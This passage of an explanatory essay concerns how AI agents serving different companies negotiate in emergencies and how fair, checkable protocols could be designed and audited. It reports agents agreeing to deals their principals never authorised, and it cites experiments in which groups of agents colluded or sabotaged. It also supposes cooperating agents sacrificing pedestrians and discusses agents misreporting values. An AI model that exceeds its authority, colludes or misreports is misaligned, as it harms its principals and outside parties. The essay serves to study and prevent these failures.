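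To ensure a fair negotiation, two robot companies would have to test their models against each other, with each model playing both roles, and repeat the test after every update. Choosing models with similar benchmark scores wouldn't ensure fairness.

The effect could be large in the bridge example. With side payments, B should tip its load, which costs 10, and the agreement saves the two principals 150 compared with a wreck. If the same 7 to 18 percentage points applied there, the choice of models would shift 10.5 to 27 from one principal to the other, more than the load is worth. If a wreck cost each side twice as much, the agreement would save 310, and the shift could reach 56. Unequal models are therefore most unfair in the emergencies where failure would do the most damage, even when neither side has a threat advantage.

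### Patience and toughness

Instructions can strongly affect a negotiation when they tell an agent how to treat delay. In most of Liang and Xu's negotiations, profits shrank with each round, and both agents' prompts included the rate for each side. These rates, which represented each side's patience, accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the agents split the profits. A company can put any rate in the prompt, regardless of how much it would actually lose from a delay.

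In Rubinstein's bargaining model, the more patient side gets the larger share, so each company gains by making its agent act more patient than it is. A grocer could tell its robot to negotiate as if the boat were an hour away. This would work like the fixed instructions Schelling described, with the same danger if both companies do it.

The models were slow even without such a trick. They agreed in 98.9% of the negotiations and, before counting delay, achieved 95.4% of the greatest possible joint profit. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium, and the delay cost between 21% and 34% of the possible profit. The flagship models took longer than the weakest ones (3.25 rounds against 2.75) but found better contracts. A better contract may justify an extra round in a supply chain, but if each extra round on the bridge carried a 10% risk that the bridge would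 open, agents that always needed three rounds would have a wreck in 19% of their meetings.

The evidence on whether toughness helps negotiating agents appears mixed. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 180,000 negotiations between agents prompted by people from over 40 countries. MIT Sloan, where most of the researchers work, reports that aggressive agents reached an impasse more often and warmer ones did better. In the experiment by Bergemann and colleagues, however, the most successful model opened with a very high price and still closed the most deals. Models that conceded quickly did badly as buyers, both in their share of the gain and in how often they reached a deal.

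The likely explanation is that the successful model started high and then made concessions, while Zhou and colleagues' aggressive pairs often failed to bring their claims together. An agent that opens with an extreme demand needs several rounds to lower it, so a strategy that works over ten rounds could be disastrous when there is time for only one or two.

Tough bargainers also do well in games where a rejected proposal does them little harm because they can make another a moment later. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with language models and with agents built on Bayesian statistics. The Bayesian agents made aggressive proposals, which other players often rejected, but still earned the most. The language models traded more conservatively and, as a group, did about as well as the people.

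*LLM Rationalis?* compared four language models with human negotiators, including in six situations where one side had more power. People adapted to the situation, but the models opened at the extremes of the possible range regardless of how much leverage they had. Such a model might not exploit a threat advantage on the bridge, but it also might not back down when its own principal had the most to lose.

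Training can make a model a tougher negotiator but cause more talks to fail. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on examples of negotiation, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gain but reduced the number of deals. Further training that rewarded the models for results restored many of the deals but reversed some of the increase in their share.

An owner might choose the tougher version even for emergencies. Suppose tougher training would cut A's payment to B from 25 to 15 but cause a wreck in one meeting out of nine. A's average loss would be about 24.4, slightly less than the 25 it pays now. B's owner would receive smaller payments and lose 60 in every extra wreck. Companies that train their agents separately, each for its own benefit, could therefore end up with far more wrecks than either would choose for both of them.

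### Deals the principal never authorised

An agent can also be too accommodating and agree to something its principal would have refused. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount and bought it for $900. In the same study, weaker agents acting as sellers earned up to 14% less profit than sellers in evenly matched pairs.

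Better models are much less likely to accept a deal that leaves their side worse off than no deal. For 200 of the products in Bergemann and colleagues' experiment, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so the right result was no deal. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum in 2.3% of those negotiations, while o3 never did. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the flagships.

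A separate, simple program could catch most of these mistakes by comparing each proposed deal with the principal's limit before the agent confirms it. On the bridge, it would compare the load's value with the most the robot is authorised to give up, which takes a fraction of a millisecond and doesn't require a language model. The check only stops agents from exceeding their limits, so a robot authorised to give up a load worth 40 could still do so when the other robot should have tipped one worth 10.

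The software also has to detect when an agent has made a promise. Bergemann and colleagues let their agents send messages in ordinary language, but offers and acceptances counted only when the agents used separate special commands for them. Two robots could similarly discuss broken tipping mechanisms or unusual cargo freely, and only a fixed command such as "yield" would bind them.

Agents that cooperate too well could harm people outside the negotiation. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. It also notes that agents currently struggle to deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals. Better negotiating skills could, for example, help the two loyal cars in the highway dilemma save their passengers by sacrificing the pedestrians.

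### What the experiments leave out

The four experiments with the most relevant designs each include part of a shared emergency:

| | Whose interests | Time limit or cost of delay | If talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Zhou and colleagues** | Two opposing groups of drivers | Five rounds, each costing 10% | A proportional share of the road |
| **Liu and colleagues** | All the cars together | Real-time driving | The cars drive without a joint plan |
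| **Bergemann and colleagues** | Buyer against seller | Ten rounds, with no cost of delay | No sale |
| **Liang and Xu** | Buyer against seller | Profits shrink each round | No contract |

None of the experiments described here combined different principals, a deadline of seconds, only losses to divide, and a fallback far worse than yielding. None had language models play the game of chicken, either. The cars in *CoLMDriver* faced real-time danger but had no conflict of interest. The agents in the trading experiments had opposing interests, but a buyer who left without a deal still had the money.

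These gaps could change the results in either direction. It is clear from the start that any agreement is better for both robots than a wreck, whereas a buyer and seller first have to find out whether a deal is possible. That should make the robots more likely to agree. But the possibility of a wreck also gives each robot a powerful threat, and a model trained to bargain hard over prices might use it.

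The bridge would make a good test. Researchers could give two models the figures for A and B, a real thirty-second clock and a radio link that loses some messages. They could then swap the models between the robots and count wrecks, wasted loads and payments. They would need many runs, because wrecks should be rare. After 600 meetings without a wreck, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 200. They would need about 3,000 meetings without a wreck to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000.

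### Negotiating on the spot or in advance

The best reason to negotiate at the moment of danger is that the agents then know things nobody knew beforehand. The grocer's robot may be carrying medicine instead of bread, or its tipping mechanism may have jammed. However, agents can share most such facts without bargaining. Under a fixed rule, both robots could send the declared value of their load and whether they can tip it, and the robot with the less valuable load would yield. A language model would help only when the situation involved something these messages could not express.

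Negotiating the rule in advance avoids the time limit, but not the problem of unequal models. If the companies used language models to draft the rule, the company with the stronger model might get better terms, which would apply at every meeting. A rule that overcharged one company by $20 per meeting would cost it $200,000 over 10,000 meetings.

Even so, an unfair rule is much easier to correct than an unfair bargain made on the bridge. People at both companies can read the draft, calculate what they would have lost under it in past meetings, and ask a lawyer or another model to check it for traps. Neither company yet knows which side of the rule it will be on. If the talks break down, they can resume the next day.

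Companies could combine the two approaches by agreeing on a default in advance and letting the agents change it if they have time. For satellites, the default might take effect 24 hours before a close approach. The operators' models could use the preceding days to discuss unusual problems, such as a faulty thruster or an observation that one operator cannot repeat. For three cars about to crash, the default would almost always apply.

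Zhou and colleagues' experiment shows a drawback of this design. When the default is reasonable, an agent loses little by holding out, so the agents may fail to reach an agreement that would be better for both. That drawback is worth accepting on the bridge, because with a reasonable default, a failed negotiation at worst wastes a load instead of wrecking two robots.

A default also limits how much a stronger model can win. Suppose the rule is that the northbound robot yields, and today that is A, whose load is worth 40. Having B tip its load instead would save 30, so the models have 30 to bargain over, instead of 150 when the alternative was a wreck. A swing of 18 percentage points would then move 5.4 from one principal to the other, instead of 27. If the default already picked B and set the refund, the stronger model would have nothing left to win.

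## How to specify a fair protocol and check it

Two companies that agree on a default in advance still have to write it down precisely enough for programmers who never meet to build robots that work together, and they need to be able to check that the robots follow it. Proving that two robots will never both hold takes only a few lines of logic, but ensuring that neither company exaggerates the value of its loads is much harder.

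### An illustrative protocol

This protocol is an invented example for the robots on the bridge. Times are measured from the bridge's announcement that it will open in thirty seconds. Tipping a load takes up to six seconds.

1. *Status*: within 3 seconds, each robot sends a message with the number of the meeting, the time, whether it can tip its load, and what its principal would lose if it did. A digital signature proves who sent each message and that nobody has altered it.
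2. *Choice*: the robot with the smaller declared loss yields, or the only one that can tip.
3. *Ties*: if the declared losses are equal, a shared coin toss decides.
4. *Promise*: by 6 seconds, the chosen robot sends a signed promise to yield and starts tipping. A robot may hold only if it has received a promise and has not made one.
5. *Timeout*: a robot that may not hold at 6 seconds tips its load. A robot that is holding also tips if it can still see the other's load on board at 12 seconds.
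6. *Log*: both robots keep every message.
7. *Settlement*: the owner of the robot that held later pays half of the other's declared loss, but never more than it would have lost under the fallback.

In the unequal bridge case (figures in hundreds of dollars), B tips its load, which costs 10, and A pays B 5. If the messages fail, both robots tip their loads and lose 50 between them, compared with 160 in a wreck. Because the fallback is now two lost loads, a flotation collar gives B no advantage, and stalling costs B 10 instead of 5.

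The limit on the payment ensures that neither principal ends up worse off than under the fallback. The braking protocol had a similar rule, but only for the total risk. Suppose B's tipping mechanism has jammed, so A has to tip a load worth 40. Half of that is 20, but B would have lost only 10 if both had tipped, so B pays 10. B also has no reason to fake a jam, because that would cost it 10 instead of 5.

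### Properties a computer can check

The most important property is that the robots' actions are compatible, meaning the robots never both hold. A robot holds only if it has received a promise from the other, and a robot that has made a promise may not hold. So if one robot holds, the other must have made a promise and may not hold, whichever messages get lost.

The proof assumes that nobody can forge a promise or reuse an old one, so every message includes the time and the meeting number. The proof doesn't guarantee that a robot will keep its promise. The check at 12 seconds covers that case by making A's safety depend on what it can see.

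To check that the robots always act before the deadline, a programmer adds up the longest time each step can take. A robot that has to tip at 12 seconds finishes by 18, which leaves 12 seconds to pass. The robots also have to calculate their choice within a guaranteed time, and comparing two numbers is easily fast enough.

Symmetry means that swapping the two robots' information swaps their roles and payments. If the robots declare losses in steps of $10 up to $5,000, there are 251,001 possible pairs, and a laptop can test them all. A rule that secretly favours one company's robots in close cases would fail this test. So would the aircraft tie-break, which always favours the same address.

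An auditor should be able to recalculate each decision from the log. Each robot keeps the other's signed messages, so neither company can later deny having sent one. The log is less useful when one robot reports sending a message that the other reports never receiving. A radio receiver on the bridge could provide a third record.

### Why a robot would lie

Without payments, B would gain by claiming a loss of 45 instead of 10. A would then tip its load, and the total loss would rise from 10 to 40. Equal sharing removes the incentive for that lie but lets B gain by claiming 39, just below A's 40. B still tips its load, but A pays B 19.5, so B gains 9.5 instead of losing 5.

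This is easiest if B sees A's figure first. If B has to guess and claims 41, A tips its load and B pays 20. The protocol should therefore make the robots commit to their figures before either reveals one. Each robot combines its figure with a long random number and sends a *fingerprint* of the result, a short code that nobody can practically reverse or match with a different figure. They reveal the figures once both fingerprints have arrived.

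The two lies leave different evidence. If B claims 45, its load survives and an inspector can open it. If B claims 39, its load ends up in the canal, so the inspector needs an invoice from before the trip, like the ones used in general average. Penalties have to be large if inspections are rare. The second lie improves B's result by 14.5, so if inspectors check one claim in 20, the penalty has to exceed 290, almost three times the value of A's robot and load together.

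### When honesty needs a subsidy

Another approach is to design payments that make honesty the best policy even if nobody checks. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that this is often impossible. Their theorem concerns a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an object. On the bridge, the object could be the right to hold. Suppose B has that right by default, so A has to tip its load unless it buys the right from B.

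A good procedure would meet four conditions:

- Both sides do best by reporting honestly.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- The right always goes to the robot with the more valuable load.
- Nobody outside has to contribute money.

No procedure meets all four if the two valuations are independent, their possible ranges overlap, and each could fall anywhere in its range. This result applies to every form of haggling as well as to direct questions about value, because a mediator could ask both sides for their true values and then haggle for them exactly as they would have.

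The robots' example shows why the procedure loses money. A's load is worth 40 and B's is worth 10, so a sale saves 30. To stop B exaggerating, the procedure can pay B a price that B's own claim does not affect, which is 40, the highest claim at which the sale would still go ahead. To stop A understating, it can charge A 10, the lowest claim at which A would still get the right. The procedure then pays out 30 more than it collects, which is the whole benefit of the sale. If each load is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 50, the average shortfall is 8.3, or about $830 per meeting. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure that meets the first three conditions needs a smaller subsidy.

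Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure completes a sale only when A's load is worth at least 12.5 more than B's. A simple game achieves this. Each side names a price, and they trade at the midpoint of the two prices if the buyer's is higher. On average, this captures 84% of the possible benefit. But if A's load is worth 30 and B's is worth 20, A offers less than 30 and B asks for more than 20, so they miss the deal and A tips the more valuable load.

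The theorem has exceptions. If every load were either bread worth 1 or laptops worth 6, a fixed price of 3.5 would meet all four conditions. The right would change hands only when the buyer had laptops and the seller had bread. Sorting loads into a few standard classes could therefore make honesty easier, although the protocol would then ignore differences within a class. The theorem also assumes that a given sum of money matters equally to a party whatever else it has. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, relax that assumption and find cases where efficient trade is possible.

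### Starting with equal rights

A more useful solution is to give neither side the right to hold. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) studies partners who each own a share of something that only one of them can keep. One of its examples involves a burden, as the bridge does. Several towns have to decide which of them will host a hazardous-waste dump and how much the others should pay it.

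A procedure can meet all four conditions if the partners own equal shares, but not if one partner owns everything. A sole owner knows it can only sell, so it gains by exaggerating its valuation. An equal partner might end up buying instead, and exaggerating could then make it pay too much. With two partners whose valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range, some procedure meets the conditions as long as neither owns more than 79%. On the bridge, a share can represent a robot's chance of being allowed to hold if the talks fail.

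Cramton and colleagues also describe a bidding game that works whenever a solution exists. For two robots with equal rights and loads worth between 0 and 50, the robot with the smaller declared loss yields, and each company pays the other *x*²/100, where *x* is its own declared loss. If B's true loss is *c*, raising its claim by one unit lowers its chance of yielding by 1/50, which saves *c*/50 on average, but raises its payment by about *x*/50. The saving equals the added payment when *x* = *c*, so B does best on average by declaring its true loss.

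In the example, A pays B 16 and B pays A 1. B tips its load and gains 5 overall, while A loses 15. If B claimed 39, it would pay 15.2 instead of 1 and lose 9.2 overall. Neither side is worse off than if both had tipped, because the robot that holds never pays more than half the value of its load.

The rule lets B gain 5 in order to get honest reports without inspections. That is less than the 15 B would gain under the usual bargaining solutions, but A pays three times as much as it would with honest equal sharing. The rule also depends on both companies' loads having the same spread of values. If one company carried only bread and the other mostly laptops, the formula would no longer reward honesty in the same way. Invoices may therefore be better for ordinary goods, with this kind of payment rule used for losses that nobody else can verify, such as a missed delivery.

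The order of the steps also matters. The robots should compare losses first and toss a coin only if the comparison ends in a tie. A similar issue arose when the US communications regulator proposed allocating mobile-phone licences by lottery. Cramton and colleagues argued that the applicants should treat their equal chances as shares and bid among themselves before the draw, because afterwards the winner would be the sole owner and letting it resell the licence would not restore efficiency.

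### Tossing a coin by radio

Two robots that don't trust each other need a way to toss a coin without a referee. In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) posed the problem with a divorced couple who live in different cities and want to toss a coin for their car, but neither will accept a toss that only the other can see.

Agents A and B can also use fingerprints to decide fairly who yields. B secretly chooses 0 or 1 at random and sends A a fingerprint of that digit combined with a long random number. A then sends its own digit, and B reveals the one it chose. If the digits match, A yields. Otherwise, B does. B cannot change its digit after seeing A's, and A cannot read B's digit from the fingerprint, so the result is fair if at least one of them chooses at random and both finish.

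But B learns the result before A does and can go silent if it loses. If the robots then tossed again, B could win three times out of four by quitting once. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that one side can bias any two-party toss by quitting at the right moment, however many messages they exchange. Ten times as many rounds can reduce that bias by a factor of about ten at most.

Under the illustrative protocol, B gains nothing by quitting. If it goes silent, A receives no promise, so both robots tip, and B still loses its load and gets no refund. B can harm A by quitting, though, which might appeal to a company that wants a rival to stop using the bridge. The bridge could prevent this by broadcasting a random digit with its 30-second warning, but both companies would then have to trust the bridge's operator.

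### What a proof can cover

The robots' protocol is simple enough to test every case, but real systems are much larger. The most detailed example is the work on ACAS X, an aircraft system that looks up its advice in a precomputed table. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with its developers to find out when the advice is safe (*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2015).

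They first worked out a *safe region* for each piece of advice, which is the set of positions and speeds from which following that advice prevents a near collision. Suppose an aircraft is flying level when the system tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The aircraft stays level until the pilot reacts, which takes at most five seconds, and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of the strength of gravity or more. It is therefore 100 feet higher after at most 10.6 seconds. Another aircraft flying level at the original height is in the safe region if it won't come within 500 feet horizontally before then.

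Jeannin and colleagues then used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, to show that the safe regions were correct. The proof covers every flight path that follows the advice, which no number of simulations could do. Finally, they compared the regions with the advice at all 648,591,384,375 points in the table.

With a three-second reaction time, the table's advice failed the safety condition at 2.3% of the points, or about 15 billion, even though other advice would have met it. The remaining 97.7% were not all safe, because they included points where no available advice met the condition. In one failure, an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards another that was 1,200 feet above it and descending at the same rate. They would have crossed safely, but the system told the first pilot to stop climbing, which led to a near collision about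 20 seconds later. The developers traced this mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing and began improving them.

Many of the 15 billion failures were less serious, because ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) allowed for one later correction, which reduced the number to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how the pilot behaved. The comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores. It covered only the points stored in the table, but the aircraft also uses values calculated between them.

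The proofs assume that the system knows both aircraft's positions exactly and that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at a constant speed. They do not cover encounters in which the other aircraft has its own avoidance system, or the adjustments ACAS X makes to coordinate with it, such as agreeing on which aircraft climbs. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates the theorem in the same conditional form, in which a safe start guarantees no collision.

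Later work relaxed some of these limits. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, treat the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft can manoeuvre independently. They prove that the first aircraft can still avoid a collision if the encounter starts in a safe region and the other aircraft cannot manoeuvre too sharply. This approach suits agents with different principals because it doesn't require the other side to cooperate. The proofs are also becoming less laborious. According to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), the original ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and a newer method can derive the safe regions automatically.

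### Promises that fit together

When different companies build the agents, someone has to check that their promises match. Phan-Minh and colleagues, whose definition of blame depends on such promises, give each car a set of guarantees and a set of assumptions about other cars. Phan-Minh and colleagues call a group *compatible* if

*G*ⱼ ⊆ *A*ᵢ for every pair of different cars *i* and *j*,

where *G*ⱼ is what car *j* guarantees and *A*ᵢ is what car *i* assumes. In words, every car behaves in a way that all the others have allowed for.

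This check would catch the earlier mismatch, where one ship gives way six minutes before a predicted collision but the other is programmed to assume it will do so at least eight minutes before. An inspector could reject the pair before either ship left port.

Phan-Minh and colleagues suggest basic guarantees for cars. A car should never make a collision inevitable. It should obey traffic law unless doing so would lead to an inevitable collision, and it may break the law to escape a deadlock if it can do so safely. But these guarantees do not determine who yields when two cars meet at debris, so a protocol also needs a rule for that.

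Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which engineers at the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017, turns some of these promises into formulas. It requires a car to stay at least this far behind the one in front:

*d* = *vr* + ½*ar*² + (*v* + *ar*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*),

where *v* and *u* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *r* is the rear car's reaction time, *a* is the most it might accelerate during that time, *b* is the braking it guarantees, and *B* is the hardest the front car might brake.

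In the three-car example, the rear car travels at 20 m/s, reacts in 0.8 seconds and can brake at 6 m/s². The middle car travels at 18 m/s and can brake at 7 m/s². If the rear car might accelerate at 2 m/s² before it reacts, it should stay about 32 m behind. It was 7 or 10 m behind, so it had broken the rule before anyone braked. The formula is a good way to prevent that emergency and assign blame for it, but it doesn't determine which neighbour the middle car should hit once the gap is too short.

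### Checking what language models agree to

A separate program can also check the messages language models send when they negotiate. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, note that the common standards for connecting AI agents specify how messages travel but don't address whether the resulting deal is efficient or hard to manipulate. They placed a checker between two agents. It blocks messages that break the protocol, such as an offer after the deadline, flags suspicious ones and records everything.

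In a test by Albayaydh and Zhao, two agents divided 100 units of each of two goods. Each agent valued one good twice as highly as the other good, and the two agents preferred different goods. The best division was worth 400 points in total, and an equal split of both goods was worth 300. The researchers ran 30 trials per condition with each of two small Llama models from Meta. Fixed message formats raised the rate of agreement from over 90% to 100%. Adding the checker made the results more consistent but hardly changed the average, which went from 76% to 78% of the maximum with one model and from 84% to 83% with the other.

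The researchers read three of the apparent failures in free conversation and found that two were real agreements. Their software had missed them because the agents had not written "accept" in the expected way. On the bridge, a missed agreement would waste a load.

The second test was an auction in which the highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid, so honest bidding was the best strategy. The bidder with the highest valuation, 90, always won. One model bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials, but the other did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. An auditor who checked only who won would have missed this difference. The inaccurate bids did no harm because the next-highest valuation was 65, but if it had been 85, a bid of 75 would have lost the auction. So even when a payment rule makes honest bidding the best strategy, a company still has to test whether its model bids honestly.

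The checker cannot detect persuasion or deception that stays within the permitted format. The method also did badly with more than two agents. When three agents had to divide five tasks, they agreed in only 1 of 24 trials, although a flaw in the test may have contributed.

### Why fairness is harder to check than safety

A single wreck is enough to prove that a protocol does not always prevent wrecks. Unfair treatment usually shows up only as a pattern over many meetings. Suppose two companies carry similar loads and should each yield half the time, but one actually yields 60% of the time. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the split is really even. The number of incidents required is about

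*n* = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194.

If the companies' robots have one such emergency a week, collecting 194 incidents takes almost four years. Detecting a 55–45 split would require 783 incidents, or 15 years. The companies would probably update their software many times in that time, so they might learn little about the current version from the early incidents. Satellite operators could collect 194 incidents in about 20 days, at the rate at which Starlink satellites dodged one Chinese satellite.

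False alarms are also a problem when an auditor compares many companies. If 20 pairs of companies all treat each other fairly, a 5% false-alarm rate will still produce one accusation on average.

The auditor should compare each decision with what the protocol requires for the loads involved, because an even split isn't always right. If one company carries bread and the other carries laptops, the bread should nearly always go into the canal. With a complete log, one wrong decision is enough to reveal a fault, so the auditor doesn't have to wait for 194 incidents.

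An auditor can't tell from the log whether the declared losses were true. An auditor comparing only averages would need about 785 declarations to detect that a company was inflating its claims by 10%, if the values of its loads typically varied by as much as their average. Matching the claims to invoices would be much faster. The auditor could also check loads from ordinary trips, because the company wouldn't know beforehand which trips would end in an emergency.

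### Who could audit, and what would remain unproved

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) points out that people often cannot supervise agents in real time, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand. It also proposes verifiable credentials to establish trust between agents. An independent laboratory could test the robots' software and certify each version. The companies' insurers could check individual incidents, since they would pay the settlements. A regulator would be best placed to look for patterns, because any two companies might share only a few emergencies, but a company that cheats everybody would stand out in the combined records.

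Each of these auditors could have a conflict of interest. A laboratory that companies pay may be reluctant to fail them, and an insurer may care less about unfairness that costs it nothing. Companies may also object to giving anyone a list of their customers' goods. The log could instead store fingerprints of the declared values, and the company would reveal the originals only for incidents the auditor selected.

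Even a certified protocol can receive wrong information. The robots' rule is a few lines of ordinary code, and a programmer can define "both robots hold" exactly. But A may use a neural network to judge from a camera image whether B has tipped its load, and nobody has an exact definition of every image in which a load is missing. A proof about the protocol therefore has to assume the network is right, just as the ACAS X proofs assumed perfect knowledge of the aircraft's positions.

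Limiting what a neural network can do is easier. Jeannin and colleagues suggested checking the table's final advice in flight and replacing it if it falls outside the safe region. The same approach works for a network that chooses manoeuvres, as long as the checker is simple and has reliable measurements. When the network supplies the measurements, the designer can at least make the system err on the safer side. If A's camera is unsure whether B has tipped, A should tip too, which may waste a load but prevents a wreck.

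The network can still be confident and wrong. Suppose that in 1 meeting out of 100, B's mechanism jams after B has promised to yield, and that in 1 meeting out of 1,000, A's camera cannot detect a jam. If the two failures were unrelated, they would cause a wreck once in 100,000 meetings. But frost could both jam the mechanism and cloud the camera, so the real risk is probably higher. A switch under B's load would be easier to test than a neural network, but A would have to trust a signal that B controls.
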